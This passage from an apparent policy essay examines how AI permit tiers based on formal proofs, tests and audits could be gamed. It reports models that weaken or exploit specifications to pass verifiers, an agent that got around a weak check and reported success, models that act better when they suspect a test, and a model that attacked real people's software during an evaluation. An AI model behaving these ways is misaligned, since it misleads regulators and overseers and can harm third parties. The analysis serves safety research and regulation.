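*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning people's intentions into the right specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) presents this as good news, because people need to review only the specification if a machine checks everything else. But developers will probably want AI to write the specifications too.

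Experiments on training AI models give unusually direct evidence about the incentive to weaken what must be proved. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When they rewarded models only for producing programs that compiled and passed the verifier, the programs passed more often, but their specifications kept getting weaker. The models left out clauses they could not get through the verifier and wrote trivial ones instead.

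The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference version. Quality stopped declining, though the models passed slightly less often. *SpecRL* (2026) guards against the same problem by giving no reward for trivial specifications, such as a requirement that "true" be true. Otherwise, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

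Models also exploit weak specifications that other people wrote. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model on programming puzzles with ready-made specifications, and its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan looked at some of the answers and found that the model had returned zero instead of solving one puzzle, because the specification required only that the result not be negative. For another puzzle, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it.

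Tan examined only a few puzzles closely, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from such tricks. He then removed tasks with misleading, revealing or trivial specifications from a larger collection of 2,334, which left 1,149. With those tasks and several attempts at each, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Tan's supervisor was Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, so people close to the proposal for a formal tier know about this problem.

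A specification can also be wrong because the AI system that wrote it had seen faulty code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for incorrect programs, and the verifier sometimes accepted those programs. In more than half of those cases (82% for GPT-5.5), the faulty code had led the model to describe the faulty behaviour as correct. Specifications that were merely too weak were less common.

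Headline success rates can hide all this. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. Nearly 95% had no formal statement of what their results should be, so the verifier checked only basic properties, such as whether the program would eventually stop.

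Those figures reflect the method more than the model. The example in the prompt contained no promise about results, and the model may just have copied its format. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which required every proof to refer to a specification. Its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests 11% of the time on one benchmark and 15% on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although mistakes in translation or in the tests could explain some of the failures.

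Philipp found similar defects in security software that AI agents had written and proved. One encoder worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a routine that derived encryption keys passed every proof even though its parts were in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

Companies differ from language models in training because their engineers can recognise an empty specification, and many would be embarrassed to submit one. But these experiments isolate the effect of rewarding a proof regardless of what it proves, and the effect is strong.

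### Why the pressure may be manageable

A written specification gives critics something definite to challenge. Shapiro could quote the profile's assumption about friendly users, and Fonseca and colleagues could show that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate requests. If a company says only that it tested a product thoroughly, critics have to find out what it tested before they can object. Making specifications public would therefore discourage the most blatant weakening, at least where publication didn't help attackers.

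Tests also depend on specifications, which are often unwritten. Somebody has to decide which results count as failures, as the shopping company's engineers did when they looked only at the daily totals. A company can also choose easy trials. If a regulator refused proofs and accepted only tests, developers would still have a reason to make the tests easy.

The comparison is uneven because a person reviewing a trial can still object to a harm that nobody wrote down. People also trust proof more, and a permit that rewarded it would give developers more to gain from narrowing the claim they prove. Both are reasons to check more carefully what a proof covers.

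Faster proofs may reduce the pressure to weaken specifications. Companies used to narrow them partly because each extra clause could take engineers months to prove. If AI agents can prove a clause in an afternoon, companies have less reason to leave it out. This helps with claims about software, such as a promise never to make the same payment twice. It helps much less with harms that nobody knows how to define, where a narrow specification may be the only kind a company can offer.

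Narrow specifications can also be reasonable, as they were for Paris Metro Line 14, where the proofs covered only safety. They become a problem when a regulator treats a proof about one hazard as evidence about the others.

### What a regulator could do

A regulator could write the specification itself, which would prevent each company from choosing its own. The American security scheme comes close to this. The approach suits products that many companies make in much the same form. But the profile that Windows met shows that an official specification can be weak, and every company that follows it will then have the same weakness. A regulator is also no better able than a developer to define "malicious use" mathematically for a frontier model.

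Regulators could set a minimum specification for each tier and let the company write its own, provided it was at least as strong. Yan and colleagues' training method suggests how a computer could check this. Their verifier confirms that a new specification applies in every situation a reference specification covers, and that its guarantees imply those of the reference.

Suppose the minimum for shopping agents was that no more than $200 a day could leave any of the customer's accounts, even if a seller was dishonest. The proof about the payment program would fail because it doesn't cover the card saved in the browser, and a proof that assumed honest sellers would fail too. A profile for friendly users would have failed a minimum that included hostile ones. Minimums therefore have to limit what a proof can assume as well as set what it must guarantee.

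Unlike a fixed specification, a minimum would let a company promise more and perhaps earn a wider permit. But the regulator must write the minimum in formal language before a computer can compare a company's promises with it. The regulator could probably do this for spending caps and kill switches, though it would have to rely on people's judgement for much of what the Future of Life Institute's top tier requires.

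A regulator could ask developers to register their specifications before building the product and to justify later changes. This would make it harder to fit the specification to the code's faults. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a similar check. It gives a model a specification and compares it with the one in the finished program to catch any clause the model has weakened or dropped. A complete ban on changes would lock in honest mistakes, however, because developers learn things as they build.

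Reviewers could be paid to try to build a harmful product that meets the specification. For the $200 cap, they might submit an agent that never misuses the payment program but empties the customer's savings using the card saved in the browser. One such example would show that the specification is too weak, and an official with no mathematical training could understand it.

Fonseca and colleagues automated part of this job. Their tool disables pieces of a working program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not require the disabled piece. For three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that disabled the protection against duplicate requests and still passed. A computer can make that many attempts far more easily than a person can.

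Reviewers can also test whether a specification rejects wrong answers. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), some programs passed verification with faulty specifications, and tests then exposed the faults. Given reports of the failures, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four programs that still had such faults. These methods are cheap enough to require for almost any permit, but they can't show that a specification is complete, because reviewers may not think of the harm that matters.

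**Regulators should grade the specification and the proof separately.** Vempaty and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports how many programs passed a verifier also report a check on the specifications. On the separate scales in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the $200 cap gets 9 out of 10 for its proof and 3 out of 7 for its specification. A developer would find it much harder to advertise that pair of scores as "formally verified safe".

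Two grades would still leave the regulator to decide whether a better proof makes up for a weaker specification. The regulator could use the inequality to decide. The company could estimate the chance that the specification fails and the residual risk, and the regulator could set a limit on their sum. With a limit of 0.005 bad days per customer per day, only the broadly tested agent would get a permit. The company with the narrowly proved agent would have a reason to work on fraud and recalls, where its remaining risk lies.

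This remedy deals most directly with the incentive, because a company no longer gains anything by moving a harm from one term to the other. Its weakness is that residual risk has to be estimated from trials, incident records or expert judgement, and no feasible number of trials could show that a harm is as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest and worst harms, a permit would therefore depend on whether people had thought of the important ways a system could cause them, however good its proof was.

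## In what other ways could the tiers be gamed?

Even with a good specification, a developer could get a permit it doesn't deserve by arranging to fall in a lower tier, submitting a product that behaves better under test than in use, hiring a lenient assessor, or writing a safety case that nobody intends to learn from. Companies in other industries have done all of these, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because nobody checked carefully.

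### Staying in a lower tier

France has unusually many companies with 49 employees, because many of its labour rules begin at 50. Thresholds for AI would probably have a similar effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties depend on revenue and AI spending, a company near a threshold could move a project into a subsidiary or let a partner pay for its computers.

The bill addresses some of these tactics. Rep. Trahan's office explains that a company must count its affiliates' spending over the previous three years, and that a model's total computation includes later substantial modifications as well as the original training run. Without the second rule, a developer could stop training just below 10²⁶ operations, release the model, and then continue training it. An independent partner's spending might still not be counted.

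If a developer trains a smaller and less dangerous model to escape the rules, the threshold has arguably done its job. The problem is a developer that escapes the rules without reducing the danger. For example, it could train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model many of the large model's abilities with much less computation.

Developers can also avoid thresholds based on capability. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, the developer of a system with all three strengths could add a button that lets a person approve 50 actions at a time. Most users would soon press it without reading anything, but the developer could argue that the system was no longer autonomous. If the regulator agreed, the system would drop from RT3 to RT2, and its developer would need a numerical bound instead of a proof.

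A regulator could respond by using several measures at once, or by putting doubtful cases in the higher tier until their developers showed they belonged in the lower one. It could also rate each system directly by the harm it might do, which would avoid arbitrary numbers but require someone to judge each system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers rate the hazards of their own designs, and Boeing's rating of one function on the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

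The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

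Boeing's engineers rated the effect of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", because they assumed pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it within seconds. A "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have required a much lower failure rate, and "catastrophic" would also have ruled out any design in which a single broken part could cause the disaster. The "major" rating let Boeing rely on one sensor and skip a more detailed analysis of how MCAS could fail.

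MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly if the sensor kept indicating a problem, but the rating stayed at "major". Some flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, and the safety assessment Boeing gave them still described the weaker version.

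Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about pilots. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The company did not share this with the FAA.

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. House investigators concluded, in a passage that Good Morning America quotes, that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny and increased pilot training requirement".

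The FAA might have noticed if its own staff had done more of the checking. But it delegates much of the work of certification to employees of the manufacturer, whom it authorises to act on its behalf, and by late 2016 it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans. These employees knew the aircraft far better than anyone at the FAA, which is a good reason to delegate, but they also worked for Boeing. *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (JURIST, 2020) lists "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over its own oversight among the investigators' five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions and concealment. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that the investigators rejected the idea that any single failure had caused the crashes. Stephen Dickson,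 who headed the FAA at the time, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings soon after take-off, and Boeing's MCAS program, working as designed, kept pushing the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control.

A 2020 US law requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating a safety assessment that depends on those assumptions. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer that wants a low hazard rating to list the assumptions behind it, and somebody outside the company would test the most important ones. In Boeing's case, that could have meant timing ordinary airline pilots' reactions in a simulator. The rating should also lapse if the product changes, as Boeing's would have when MCAS became four times as strong.

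### Behaving well during the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but broke the legal limits on the road. In the laboratory, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, so its wheels turn but nobody moves the steering wheel. Software in Volkswagen's cars used signs like this to recognise a test, and ran the emissions controls properly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

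Volkswagen's cars would have kept passing laboratory tests. The cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions while driving them on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the cheating in September 2015 after American regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models. The European Union has since added emissions tests on public roads.

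Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

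A model that considers that it may be in a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic's audits tried to measure whether this awareness made a difference, using tools that examine the model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of a test shaping a specific choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

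*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of how large this effect could be. Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, took a dishonest shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an inspector who announced the test would see about a fifth as much cheating as one who didn't.

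This could badly weaken a tier that rests on tests. Suppose the shopping agent suspects a test on 96% of its 3,000 simulated days, behaves perfectly on those days, and never suspects a test when it works for real customers. Only the other 120 days give evidence about how it will treat those customers. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its daily failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 40. If the agent recognised every test, the tests would set no upper limit, however many days the engineers ran.

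Those are worst-case assumptions, and a model that notices one kind of test may not notice another. But a regulator can't tell from a run of clean results how close a model is to the worst case. Models may also be most likely to suspect a test where good evidence matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, and much more often in scenarios such as those about resisting shutdown. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have noticed a test.

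A failed test is still useful evidence. During an evaluation by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought that nothing was real. A regulator could therefore still refuse permits because of failed tests, while giving much less weight to a pass.

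Evaluators are responding by trying to make tests look more like ordinary use, studying what happens inside the model, and monitoring it after release. The Institute for Security and Technology wants less reliance on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Utah's prescription pilots already work somewhat like this.

But monitoring a model in use is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. A capable model might also realise it was in the closely supervised stage of a pilot. The regulator would learn more from checks the model couldn't predict, especially after supervision had loosened.

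### Choosing the assessor

A company that hires its own assessor has a reason to pick a lenient one, which gives assessors who want more work a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how serious this problem can be and tested a remedy.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could be struck off. Yet plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. For most plants, even the average price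 was less than the cost of doing the work properly, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed fee that covers the cost of the work |
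| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A 20% chance that another team repeats the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depends on how well the readings match the repeats |

Repeat readings at the ordinary plants showed that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were only just below it, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. Under the reformed system, false passes fell by 80%, to about 6% of audits.

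Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the usual arrangement corrupted ordinary auditors, and that removing a few dishonest ones would not have fixed the problem. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

Duflo and colleagues changed four things together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, and they warn that other sectors may differ. AI certainly differs in that a second technician can measure the same chimney a fortnight later, but there is no equivalent check on a judgement that a safety case is convincing. A regulator could still rerun a random sample of the assessor's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the assessor which ones.

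AI developers are about to start with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which companies hire their own auditors. To meet the White House's December 31 deadline, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged to do so (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also hire their own verifiers, but would have to choose ones with a government licence.

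Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The SAFE AI Act would avoid the issue of payment because government evaluators would do the testing, as Hashim and colleagues explain. But those evaluators would work inside the companies, and Boeing's influence over the FAA suggests that a government body can also grow too close to a company it oversees.

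### A safety case as paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Engineers had added equipment to the Nimrod over several decades, including parts for air-to-air refuelling, and nobody had properly considered how fuel might reach hot pipes. Haddon-Cave thought the safety case had been the best opportunity to find this danger, and that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

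BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards it listed in the Nimrod safety case "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off. Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a document to finish, and they had little reason to hide the fire hazard because they had never really found it.

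A tier system could easily encourage developers to write safety cases that look thorough but aren't sound. An official with a checklist can confirm that a safety case has a section on cyberattacks much more quickly than she can judge whether the section is right. AI models can also quickly produce hundreds of pages of fluent argument, so length and polish no longer show that anybody thought hard about the dangers.

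Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and, where possible, written in-house. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for danger. Brundage and colleagues, who worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

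A regulator could also pay a second team to argue that the system is unsafe. It could ask the developer what it changed because of the safety case. If the developer changed nothing, either the design was excellent from the start or, more likely, nobody looked for problems.

### Which of these would proof prevent?

Formal proof works best against products that behave differently under test. A proof covers every situation the specification mentions, so there is no test for the program to detect. If regulators had made Volkswagen prove that its software never weakened the emissions controls except in a few listed conditions, the test-detecting code would have made the proof impossible. Likewise, the shopping agent can't exceed the $200 cap in the payment program, whether or not it detects a test. This protection extends only as far as the proof, and nobody can yet prove much about how a frontier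 model itself behaves.

Proof also leaves less to a lenient assessor's discretion. An auditor in Gujarat could write down a lower number, but a company can't get a proof with a missing step past a proof checker. Somebody still has to decide whether the specification and the assumptions are good enough, and a company could shop for a person who is easily satisfied. It might try harder to find one in the top tier, where that person's judgement could decide whether it gets a permit to sell a frontier model.

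Requiring proof does not stop developers from avoiding thresholds, and could make avoidance more common. A developer in too low a tier never has to prove anything, and the more a proof costs, the more a developer gains by staying out of the tier that requires one. A proof that MCAS met its requirements also would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the requirements were flawed. At best, engineers attempting a broader proof about the whole aircraft would have had to write down their assumption that the sensor was right or that pilots would react within seconds, and somebody might have questioned it.

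A proof could worsen the kind of complacency behind the Nimrod's safety case. The aircraft's thirty years of flying convinced people that they didn't need to look for hazards, and a valid proof could easily do the same. The shopping company, for example, might write 40 careful pages about its payment program and one sentence about the card saved in the browser.

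## Can a regulator check the evidence?

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, which is a large part of why proofs appeal to regulators. Anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes a search. Similarly, a proof checker only has to confirm each step, however long the proof took to find. At the Darlington nuclear station, people did this kind of checking by hand for a year. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker can now check the main mathematics library for Lean, a widely used proof tool, in about 100 seconds, though the library has 2.5 million lines.

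A regulator could therefore check a proof without employing anyone able to write it.

### Code that carries its own proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described a method called proof-carrying code, which he had worked on with Peter Lee. They wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program at full speed without trusting the stranger. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (2007), a set of slides on their work, lists the steps. If a regulator applied them to the shopping company's payment program, they would go roughly like this:

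1. The regulator publishes a safety policy in formal language, such as the $200 daily cap.
2. The company compiles its program, proves that the compiled code obeys the policy, and submits the code and the proof together.
3. The regulator runs a tool over the code. The tool works out the exact statement that must be true if this code is to obey the policy.
4. A proof checker confirms that the company's proof establishes that statement.
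5. The program runs, with no further checks to slow it down.

The regulator derives the statement from the code it has received, so the company can't substitute a valid proof about some other program, and nobody has to rely on a signature or a reputation. If somebody later deleted the instruction that enforces the cap, the tool would produce a different statement, and the old proof would not prove it.

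The regulator does have to rely on the tool in step 3, since a mistake there would make the regulator ask for a proof of the wrong thing. Later researchers moved the description of what each machine instruction does from the tool to the published policy. This left less code to trust but made the proofs more complicated.

### Faults in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. A user could put nonsense there and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A company could have used the same bug to make the kernel accept a proof that an unsafe model was safe.

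Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. More worryingly, the same false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer in another language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought this was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. Training an AI prover to get its proofs accepted can reward it for finding faults like these, and strong models seem to be good at finding them.

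A false proof can also fool a user without fooling the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual tick marks beside a few lines of nonsense. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, which misbehaved when asked for a character at an extremely large position. An official who looked only for the tick marks would have approved the proof.

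Lean's developers responded by making it easy to export a finished proof and check it again in separate programs. Lean now comes with four extra checkers. AI models wrote one of them and, under close human supervision, proved that whatever it accepts is free of contradictions. The compiler that turns this checker into a running program could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in a different language with a different compiler. A false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses, which would be hard to do by accident. A regulator could run all of them at almost no cost.

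The size of proofs is a more practical problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A regulator should probably not borrow a machine from the company whose proof it is checking. De Moura mentions a proof of more than 50 million lines and says the current way of using outside checkers does not scale to proofs that large.

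### What the statement means

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody else has to confirm that the statement means what the law means. Karazoupis (2026) shows the difference with an example in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and nobody expects a short proof of it. Karazoupis wrote a version for even numbers from 6 upwards that requires the sum of the two primes minus the target number to be zero, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, the answer is zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts as zero, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for 20 and every other target. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written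 is true.

The shopping company could easily do the same thing by accident. Suppose its engineers wrote the cap in Lean as "200 minus the day's spending is never less than zero", using natural numbers, which cannot be negative. If the agent spent $500, Lean would calculate 200 − 500 as zero, so every program would meet the specification, however much it spent.

An expert would spot that line quickly. Longer specifications are much harder to read because their meaning depends on other definitions. Xena gives the example of a huge theorem classifying the building blocks of symmetry, which the company Axiom's AI system recently proved in Lean. The statement takes a few lines but rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that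 the system had proved the theorem. That is decent evidence in mathematics, because a wrong definition usually makes a famous theorem false. But a wrong definition in a safety specification may just make the proof easier, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification's definitions are right.

A regulator also has to check that the formal statement covers the main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a busy official could easily assume so.

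Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show more generally that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal language, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than problems already known to be unsolvable by computer. As an example, they show that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof it came with. That mismatch might not matter to a regulator, which needs only the right statement and any valid proof of it. The general result also does not rule out translating one particular rule. But statutes are far vaguer than mathematics papers. When a law forbids "unreasonable" risk, somebody with legal authority has to choose a precise meaning, and a computer cannot check whether the choice was right.

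Assumptions need another kind of checking. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, but an assumption about the world often sits inside a definition, such as a model of how the processor behaves. An inspector has to find the assumption and then check whether it is true. For the payment program, she could unplug the computer to see whether the day's total survives, or read the bank's contract to see what happens when a payment request arrives twice.

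### Is this the system that passed?

In Necula's arrangement, the person who checks the code also runs it. A regulator checks code that the company will run on its own computers, so the regulator needs a way to know that the company hasn't changed it.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The regulator can print the fingerprint of the approved payment program, or of a model's weights, on the permit. Comparing the installed file's fingerprint with the one on the permit catches honest mistakes, such as a technician installing last month's version, but not a company that reports the right fingerprint while running something else.

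In hardware attestation, a chip reports which software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. The regulator has to trust the chip and its maker, but not the company's staff. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, this is available now, within limits that the vendors declare. For the H100, a common AI chip, the declared protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem for a regulator because the company it is checking owns the building the chips are in.

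A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a model's calculations correctly without revealing the model's weights or relying on a trusted chip. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic and collaborators, 2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It can then attach a proof to each reply showing that the committed model produced it.

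Until recently, verifiable inference was far too slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that the best methods were thousands of times slower than normal inference. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives the new figures for a model with 400 billion parameters.

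| Step | Cost with FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing the proofs | 72 to 94 times the computing needed to run the model; about 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second on one H100 |
| Storing a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |

A regulator would need proofs for only a random sample of replies, which matters because no company would pay 72 times as much for every reply. Suppose a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies. By the rule of three, if the regulator picked 300 past replies at random and demanded proofs, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those replies. At the speeds in the table, with about 1,000 tokens per reply, the provider could produce all 300 proofs on a single chip in about 47 minutes, and the regulator could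 check them in under an hour and a half. The provider would have to keep records good enough to repeat the calculation, and the regulator would have to choose from replies that customers had actually received.

Spot checks would not catch a company that swapped the model for only one customer. They also cannot cover models that the company runs privately, because no outsider receives a reply to check. FlashProve is also new, and its developers do not guarantee that the paper, the formal version in Lean and the running code match.

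*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less computation. The provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it writes each reply, which a checker can use to detect changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker has to run the same model to make the comparison, so the method suits a regulator that already holds a copy of the weights, which few developers would be happy to hand over.

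All these methods identify a system but don't show whether it is safe. A zero-knowledge proof that a reply came from a particular model is valid even if the reply explains how to poison a reservoir.

### Evidence that needs judgement

Most of the evidence about a frontier model is not a proof, and an assessor needs a lot of private material to judge it. Brundage and colleagues list the model's internals, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of who decided what, and interviews with staff. Auditors should see more of this material when the audit is meant to give more assurance. To protect secrets, they suggest letting only some auditors see the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the company may read.

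Anthropic recently invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and gave it about as much access as any outsider has had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that donations fund METR, so it was more independent than an assessor who depends on the developer's fees.

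METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish was mostly benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

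According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a document explaining what is speeding up a company's research would be very useful to its rivals. But outsiders can check only the weaker part of the argument and have to take METR's word for the rest.

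METR had at least negotiated the right to say that redactions had been made and whether they mattered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers might have thought the case rested entirely on the benchmark scores.

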